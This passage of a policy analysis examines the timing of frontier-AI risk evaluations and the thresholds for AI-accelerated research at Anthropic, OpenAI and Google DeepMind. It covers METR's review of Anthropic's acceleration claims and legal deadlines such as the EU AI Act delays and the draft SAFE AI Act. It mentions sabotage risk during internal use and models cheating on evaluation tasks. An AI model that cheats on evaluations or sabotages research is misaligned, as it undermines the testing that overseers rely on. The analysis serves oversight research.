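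If effective compute grows ninefold a year, waiting three more months uses up a factor of 1.7 of the buffer. The delay is worthwhile if it lets testers find abilities they would otherwise have missed and that are worth more than a 1.7-fold increase in effective compute. This seems plausible for 2024, when some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic techniques. By the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pre-training could be worth much more than that. At 81-fold growth, the same delay uses up a factor of three. Better tests could still be worth that much, but the case for waiting is weaker, especially once testers already use the obvious techniques.

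Running the tests takes much less time than a 3.8-month interval. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could finish in a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because software fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check whether the model cheated. Designing tests that the newest models can still fail takes longer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite were eight hours or longer, and by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

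A developer could run quick tests often and thorough ones twice a year, and run the next thorough test early if a quick result is surprising. This would work well for cyberattacks but less well for biology, where leading models already pass most of the quick tests, so another pass reveals little.

### Internal use before release

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it, so tests timed to a public release can come too late. By then, staff may have given the model access to the company's code and to the training of its successors. Sabotage and automated research, two of the dangers Anthropic's current policy covers, could arise before any customer uses the model.

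The policy covers part of this period. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, which could come long after staff start using the model. The rule therefore relies on a forecast that the company will notice the added risk soon after internal use begins.

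The regular Risk Reports can also be out of date. Since July 2026, Anthropic has allowed them to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so that the reports can be more thorough. If the next report comes six months later, readers will by then be relying on information up to seven months old. In seven months, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold at the ninefold annual rate and 13-fold at the 81-fold rate.

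METR's published trend has a similar lag, because METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. If a company used each new model for three months before release and time horizons kept doubling at the latest rate, the best time horizon inside the company would be about 1.8 times the best public one.

Pausing releases can make this gap longer. The pause Anthropic announced in November 2026 applies to general release. If the company keeps using new models internally, no release will prompt a separate analysis, and outsiders will depend on the scheduled Risk Reports and the 30-day rule. A policy could close the gap by requiring tests before staff first use a model for research, but this would delay the research.

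## Thresholds defined by a rate of AI progress

AI that speeds up AI research would leave less time to prepare for every other danger, so the leading companies have thresholds for it too. Anthropic added one in October 2024 because it thought such models could cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate them. Testers can't divide this danger into stages, as they can a biological attack, because nothing like it has happened before. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold should depend on how fast AI is improving, because nobody can yet model the harm.

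These thresholds need a baseline, a past or expected rate of AI progress to compare with the current rate. Choosing one involves forecasting how fast AI would have improved without help from AI. For example, a company that compares progress in 2026 with progress in 2024 assumes that human researchers would have kept up their 2024 pace without AI's help, though their budgets may have grown and the easiest ideas may have run out.

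### Three definitions of acceleration

There are two ways to meet the July 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

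A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it causes "generational" improvements, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model has helped to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The policy doesn't specify how many times faster progress must be, which historical period to compare it with, or how long the acceleration must last. Whether the threshold works depends mostly on how strictly the company's managers interpret "substantially".

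### How Anthropic redefined its baseline

In March 2025 Anthropic split its original threshold in two. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's baseline up to version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, was the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024.

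Outsiders could estimate the historical average rate of progress themselves, which is an advantage. But that average is a good baseline only if progress without AI's help would have stayed close to it. If investors suddenly paid for far more computing power, progress could reach twice the historical average with little help from AI.

Version 3.1, in April 2026, instead compared progress with "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". This separates the effect of AI from the effect of money, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's researchers would progress without AI tools. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes to make the threshold match its intent.

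Under the new baseline, the company could meet the threshold without improving its models any faster than before. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools brought it back up, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. In July, version 3.4 ruled this out by requiring progress to be twice as fast as the rate expected without AI and also twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has seen without much AI help, over at least three model generations.

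The table applies the three definitions to invented cases in which a capability index rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 15 points a year during the fastest extended period. It leaves out the condition about causes.

| Situation | Rate without AI | Actual rate | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a slowdown | 7 | 15 | Not met (needs 20) | Met (needs 14) | Not met (needs 30) |
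| Much more spending, little AI help | 25 | 28 | Met (needs 20) | Not met (needs 50) | Not met (needs 50) |
| AI doubles the fastest earlier pace | 15 | 32 | Met (needs 20) | Met (needs 30) | Met (needs 30) |

Anthropic explained that if AI only offsets a slowdown, there could be a strong argument for expecting steady progress to continue. The threshold is meant to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rather than steady pace.

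This is reasonable, but it relies on a forecast that the slowdown will last. In the first row, AI roughly doubles the rate of progress from 7. If new data centres brought the underlying rate back to 15 and AI still doubled it, progress would jump to about 30 without any warning from this threshold. The company would also depend on AI for half of its progress, which matters for the risk of sabotage, though Anthropic has a separate threshold for that risk.

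The threshold in version 3.4 can only be harder to meet than the one in version 3.1, because it keeps the old comparison and adds another. Anthropic used three baselines in less than five months and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic was clear about what it feared, but it apparently had no settled view of how fast AI would improve without AI's help.

### Twice for a year, or five times for three months

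Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's threshold of twice the baseline rate can represent the same amount of extra progress as OpenAI's threshold of five times, because OpenAI's faster rate has to last for a shorter time.

Suppose that capability grows exponentially at rate r from a starting level C₀. After a time Δ, in years, it will be C₀e^(rΔ). If r₀ is the baseline rate, the ratio of actual capability to what the baseline would have produced is:

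e^((r − r₀)Δ)

For Anthropic's threshold, r is 2r₀ and Δ is one year, so the ratio is e^(r₀). For OpenAI's, r is 5r₀ and the faster rate lasts m months, so the ratio is e^(4r₀ × m/12), or e^(r₀m/3). The two ratios are equal when m is 3.

The result is the same if capability grows linearly. The extra progress is then (r − r₀)Δ, which is r₀ for Anthropic and 4r₀ × m/12 for OpenAI, and these are again equal when m is 3. A company that advances at five times the baseline rate for three months makes 15 months of ordinary progress, which puts it 12 months ahead. A company that advances at twice the baseline rate for a year makes 24 months of ordinary progress, so it also ends up 12 months ahead.

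The derivation assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average from 2018 to 2024, and that OpenAI means three months by "several months". If OpenAI means six, its threshold requires two years of extra progress.

Even with equal gains, the two thresholds might not take effect at the same time. A company that moved steadily at three times the baseline would be a year ahead of trend after six months. It would meet Anthropic's speed test but never OpenAI's, however long the acceleration lasted. OpenAI's threshold will therefore protect against runaway progress only if a threefold acceleration is manageable without it, or if another rule applies first.

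Anterola and colleagues propose progress at five times the trend for at least three months as a common minimum for all three companies. A company that kept up this pace for three months and then fell back to its baseline would still average twice the baseline over the year, so it would also satisfy Anthropic's test of speed. The proposal is compatible with Google DeepMind's threshold because that threshold is worded so openly.

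### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues applied their proposal to Claude Mythos Preview, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different selection of benchmarks, and published a chart of the results when it released the model on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the recent rate of progress was:

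(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

For the baseline, they used the period from Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 and came out 357 days later:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 61 days before Mythos Preview, scored 152. Starting from that model instead gives a ratio of 3.29, but 61 days is less than the three-month minimum.

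Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview did not cross their fivefold threshold. The ratio of 2.66 is well above Anthropic's multiple of two, but that multiple refers to a year of progress. Over 134 days, a ratio of 2.66 amounts to about seven months of extra progress (1.66 × 134 days), while both companies' thresholds correspond to about twelve months. The ratio also does not measure how much of the speed came from AI.

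The choice of baseline period changes the result a good deal, as the same five scores show.

| Baseline period | Points a year | Ratio for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2024 to February 2025) | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 (March 2024 to November 2025) | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 9.4 | 4.7 |

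The ratio in the last row is close to five, and the scores are imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read them from a chart. If Opus 4.5 had scored 144 instead of 145, that ratio would be 5.8. Nine months is too short for a good baseline, but Google DeepMind's term "historical rates" would permit it. Anthropic's current rule uses the fastest extended period, which suggests using the first row. The conclusion that the rate is at least twice the baseline is more robust, because the ratio would fall below two only if the baseline exceeded 21.8 points a year.

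The baseline also depends on which models it includes. Epoch AI separately marks the best models that do not reason at length before answering. The top score among these on its public index rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or 9.5 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length and Claude 3 Opus could not, so the 16.4-point baseline includes any one-time gain from reasoning. Whether that gain belongs in a forecast of ordinary progress depends on how often one expects researchers to make comparable discoveries. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI compares several trend shapes, including separate lines for models with and without reasoning.

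Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test is slow to react. Anthropic made the gains in Mythos Preview before it could use the model to help with research. Since the public often knows only release dates, a company could also stay below the threshold by delaying a release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic states in its Risk Reports whether it thinks it has met the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and its framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated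 R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity findings, says the company was less confident in this rating than before because the best tests of research tasks no longer separated one model from the next. Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

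METR read a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

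METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold. Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.00, so Anthropic's public statement was more definite than its evidence justified.

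### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR also independently assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from August to October, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

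Most of the team supported the estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval captured all the uncertainty, the true ratio would have roughly a 40 percent chance of being above two.

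The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

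Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration, from about 1.7 in an Anthropic system card to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos Preview. An outsider who relied on public releases would have had a weaker case that the threshold was near.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next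 year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Her conclusion is natural given METR's findings that progress had about doubled and that AI was the main cause. It is less certain under a strict reading of version 3.4, because METR and Anthropic used different baselines.

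If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.67. For AI to have doubled the rate with the same 80 percent share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. The policy is not entirely consistent on this point, because its second condition requires only that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling.

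METR's historical period also mixes faster and slower progress. According to the scores Anterola and colleagues used, Anthropic's models improved by 16.4 points a year in the first part of the period and by 13.3 points a year over almost exactly the whole period. If 16.4 points a year counts as Anthropic's fastest extended rate, METR's index ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Another adjustment would instead raise the ratio. Anthropic's baseline is supposed to exclude significant help from AI, but its researchers already had AI coding tools in 2024 and 2025. If those tools had sped up progress by just over 5 percent, a ratio of 1.9 would become 2.0. METR's evidence therefore makes it plausible, but does not establish, that Anthropic had met its threshold by October.

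### What the public could not check

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

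There is a serious reason to keep part of the evidence private, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would also be a guide to doing it. But the public evidence is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold, so readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment, which METR says is not ideal.

METR has some independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR warned that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation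 between capabilities and safety.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and stated in the system card that the new model had not met the threshold. But in an amended filing the next day, Anthropic said that the company had met it.

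Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects. The system card was about a model that already existed. The filing relied on future models and on the company's overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Suppose a company is progressing at 1.7 times its baseline rate, and this multiple has been rising by 0.1 a month. The company has not observed a doubling, but it can reasonably expect one in three months.

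Most forecasts in safety rules have to be inferred, but Anthropic has publicly stated the one that triggers this threshold. Using a forecast as the trigger is right for a danger that could grow quickly, because a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would learn of the acceleration after much of it had happened. METR's index comparison, for instance, needed about a year of scores.

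Anthropic's policy doesn't say how soon the doubling must come or how probable it must be. One manager could declare the threshold met on a 30 percent chance of a doubling within two years, while another could wait for a 90 percent chance within three months. Outsiders would see the same announcement in both cases and could not later score it as a forecast. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a probability and a date.

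The declaration's effect is also unclear. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But the threshold for acceleration describes a whole company's progress. If Anthropic has met it because of models it has yet to build, it is unclear from the definition whether any current model counts as highly capable.

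### Google DeepMind's steady trend

A month before Anthropic's declaration, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

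The two companies may simply differ. They use different indexes and baselines, and METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers suggests that progress had accelerated less outside Anthropic. Google DeepMind's finding was also easier to report, because a steady index meets none of the three companies' current thresholds.

The index could also stay steady if AI were contributing substantially but only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the situation that Anthropic excluded in July. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark is compatible with the October report if AI had been offsetting a slowdown, or if progress had picked up since. The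 company has not published enough to show which explanation is right.

### Does faster work mean faster progress?

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the amount of AI-written code is an unreliable measure of progress. Claude also wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged, yet the two companies reported very different effects on research speed.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that code output is still informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa found that if each line was as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could accomplish. Others at METR disagreed.

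His argument is strongest against the view that coding is just one step in a fixed process. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and each project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, then eliminating coding time could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that researchers changed how they work, or that much of the extra code is less valuable. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader described the second possibility on their own team, which could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

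Staff estimates are higher still. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and overall progress may speed up by less than individual work does because staff may still wait days for a training run.

Even an accurate productivity figure would have to be converted into a rate of progress. Cotra does this in two steps. Overall progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computation, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. In Anthropic's 81-fold illustration of doubled progress, if computation still grew threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold instead of threefold. That is three times the original rate, because threefold annual growth takes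 three years to reach 27-fold (3³ = 27).

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple that rate. The table uses these assumptions and does not account for good ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in algorithmic improvement | Speed-up in overall progress |
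|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Kwa's lower limit and METR's estimate are therefore consistent, but doubling productivity would fall far short of Anthropic's threshold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra thinks that doubling the rate of progress requires a labour speed-up of about tenfold, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up that staff reported.

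The match depends on labour's share of research output, which nobody has measured well. If that share were 30 percent instead of half, a 12-fold speed-up would raise overall progress by a factor of only about 1.55. The staff's figure could therefore mean that the threshold has been met or that it has been missed by a wide margin. Benchmark scores have faults too, but they at least measure improvement in the models, which is what the thresholds are about.

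## Deadlines and review clauses in law

Legislators choose a law's start date and review schedule before they know what AI models will be able to do by then, and they seldom state the forecasts these choices imply. A start date 18 months away implies that the country can tolerate 18 months without the law. A review clause, which requires officials to revisit a rule at set intervals, implies that the rule will work well enough until someone has reviewed and changed it.

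### The EU's phased dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties came later. Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Rules for "high-risk" systems, which have sensitive purposes such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules were due to apply from August 2027.

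EU lawmakers postponed both high-risk dates in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, now law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for the sensitive uses will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The amendment also added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply. The delay therefore affects particular uses of AI and leaves the rules for the most advanced models unchanged.

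The lawmakers' stated reason, in recital 2 of the text published by the Council of the EU, was the "delayed preparation of standards", the technical documents that show companies how to comply. That reason has little to do with the pace of AI. The 2024 timetable had depended on a forecast of response, in the terms used earlier, because it assumed that standards bodies would finish in time, and they didn't.

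A long delay is therefore poor evidence that legislators expect slow progress. A company can't show that its recruitment software meets a standard that hasn't been written yet. If the law forced it to comply anyway, it might guess at the requirements or withdraw a useful product, and inspectors would have little to check the software against. But whatever the reason for the delay, it still has to be tolerable. Job applicants will wait 16 more months for the Act's protection, although European discrimination and data protection laws cover them in the meantime.

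The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have avoided the need to forecast when the standards would be ready. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead made those the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice as in 2026.

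### An American draft and a voluntary accord

The US SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with no legal force, would regulate the most advanced models directly. Its name stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and the text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported.

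The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require limits on how fast a company's models improve. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this delay as the draft's biggest problem.

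As an exception, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. This makes the wait more tolerable, provided the Secretary learns of a danger in time to act. If evaluators start work inside companies only when the 18-month measures take effect, the Secretary will depend until then on voluntary testing and on what companies choose to report.

The White House accord has much shorter deadlines. Six companies signed it in September 2026, making four commitments without dates. On 3 December the White House announced a timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will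 also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

The accord is voluntary. Stan also points out that it sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. These four weeks lead only to the start of preparations, whereas the 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act ends with binding duties, so the shorter period doesn't show that the White House expects faster progress. The timetable leaves out the more important forecast, which is how long the public can wait for an audit.

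### Converting a delay into capability

Time horizons offer a rough way to express a delay as a change in what models can do. If the horizon doubles every D months, a delay of W months multiplies it by:

2^(W/D)

The table uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and its 2025 estimate of seven months. For the EU, it counts only the time the Omnibus added, and for the accord, it counts from the 3 December announcement.

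| Rule | Legal status in early December 2026 | Delay | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Discussion draft | 18 months after enactment | 32-fold (5 doublings) | 6-fold (2.6 doublings) |
| EU high-risk duties, sensitive uses | Law; duties not yet in application | 16 months | 22-fold | 4.9-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, regulated products | Law; duties not yet in application | 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
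| White House accord, minimum standards | Voluntary | 59 days | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If Congress enacted the draft SAFE AI Act today and the longest horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, before most of the Act's measures began. With a seven-month doubling time, it would reach 160 hours, or four weeks of work.

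Such a projection can be far off. In March 2025, when METR published its estimate of a seven-month doubling time, the longest horizon was about an hour. A legislator who relied on that estimate would have expected about seven hours by November 2026, 20 months later. METR reported up to 27 hours, though on a harder set of tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time would have given 47 hours, which was too fast for the period as a whole.

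Suppose a law aims to prevent a harm that becomes possible once models have a time horizon of X hours. By the same arithmetic, starting from 27 hours, an 18-month delay is safe only if X is above 864 at the recent pace, or above 160 at the slower one. Nobody knows X for any serious danger, and it may not exist for dangers that depend on something other than long software tasks. But a sponsor who considers 18 months acceptable could at least say which harms they expect a model to be unable to cause even when it can do several weeks of a programmer's work.

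A 32-fold longer horizon does not mean 32 times the risk, because the measure covers mainly software tasks and risk also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has, and how well defenders use the same technology. The conversion is most informative for cyberattacks, but even there a longer horizon could help people who repair software as much as people who attack it.

The conversion is less informative for the EU's high-risk duties, because a company may use the same recruitment software in 2027 as in 2026, and that software will not improve just because the best models have. The greater problem is that new products will appear while the standards bodies work. They might finish a standard for programs that rank applications just as employers start using agents that also interview applicants and make offers.

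The extension to August 2027 for general-purpose models that were already on the market is easier to defend, because most of them will be far behind the best available by then. It relies only on the forecast that these old models will stay tolerable, which is safer than forecasting what new ones will do.

### How long it takes to change a rule

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary, in the light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms can favour a lower threshold, while more efficient hardware can favour a higher one. Heim and Koessler would also have regulators consider two factors that are not among the article's examples, namely how many people are able and willing to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

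The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't need a full vote of Parliament and the Council. It consults experts from the member states and normally publishes its draft for four weeks of comments. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The formal steps therefore take about four to seven months, plus drafting time. If training computation for the largest models grows fivefold a year, it will grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in that time, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up.

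The harder part has been deciding to change the threshold at all. The Commission had not committed to a change 20 months after the Act entered into force, and Ansari notes that Article 51(3) contains no automatic formula. The recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 came with a call for periodic review. The review matters more than the new number, because a tenfold increase would keep pace with the largest models for only about 17 months.

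When lawmakers are under pressure, amending the Act itself need not take much longer than adopting a delegated act. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The process took 250 days, long enough for 2.3 doublings of the time horizon at the latest rate, and finished six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". Companies had to prepare for the old deadline until it was almost certain to be replaced.

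The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, so 250 days is a poor guide to how long a contested change would take. Lawmakers who want to relax a duty also have a deadline, because the duty will start if they do nothing. Lawmakers who want to make a threshold stricter have no such deadline.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definitions should keep up with the frontier of AI development. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply and that a developer can check before training, which favours definitions based on computation over ones based on tested capabilities.

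The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. Ordinary California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. If something important happened just after the January 2027 review, the department might not report on it until January 2028, and a new definition passed that year would apply from January 2029. The largest training runs could have grown 25-fold in those two years. The legislature could act without waiting for a report, and it can make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. An annual review therefore amounts to a forecast that the definitions will stay useful for about two years, or that legislators will notice when they don't.

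Executive action is the fastest way to change thresholds and deadlines. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Secretary replace the order's thresholds with new technical conditions and update them regularly, without a vote in Congress. The Secretary had not put new conditions into force when President Trump revoked the order, 15 months after President Biden signed it. The signatories to the White House accord could likewise change their deadlines at a single meeting, but any of them could withdraw.

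### The thresholds for exporting computers

The United States has tried before to regulate computers with a fixed performance threshold, which ordinary products kept exceeding. During the 1990s it required exporters to get a licence before selling powerful computers to many countries, because buyers might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which officials could calculate from a machine's specifications.

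In 1994 the US government raised the threshold at which a computer counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The following year it asked how long any such threshold could last. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University, argued that a defensible threshold had to lie between a lower and an upper limit, and that both limits could change.

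The lower limit was the performance of the most powerful computers that the government could not realistically control. A computer is hard to control if it is small and cheap, if dealers have sold thousands, or if foreign companies offer an equivalent. It is also hard to control if buyers can build it by adding processors to a permitted machine. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart could estimate how fast this limit would rise from the products manufacturers were planning.

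For the upper limit, they examined how much computing power military uses such as weapons design and submarine detection needed. A threshold made sense only if some important uses needed more power than the uncontrollable computers could supply. If the lower limit rose above what all of those uses needed, controls would burden exporters without denying anything to an adversary.

The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by 1997. Many American military applications needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or at least 10,000. On these figures, the level beyond control was rising by roughly 25 percent a year. At that rate, it would have passed 10,000 MTOPS around the end of 1998, so an official reading the study in 1995 could have seen that a threshold of 7,000 would need replacing within a few years.

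The Clinton administration announced new levels in October 1995. It sorted countries into four tiers and put China, Russia, India, Pakistan and about 50 others in the third. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in those countries, or one above 2,000 to a military buyer. The level for civilian buyers then rose as follows.

| Announced | Licence level for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
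|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

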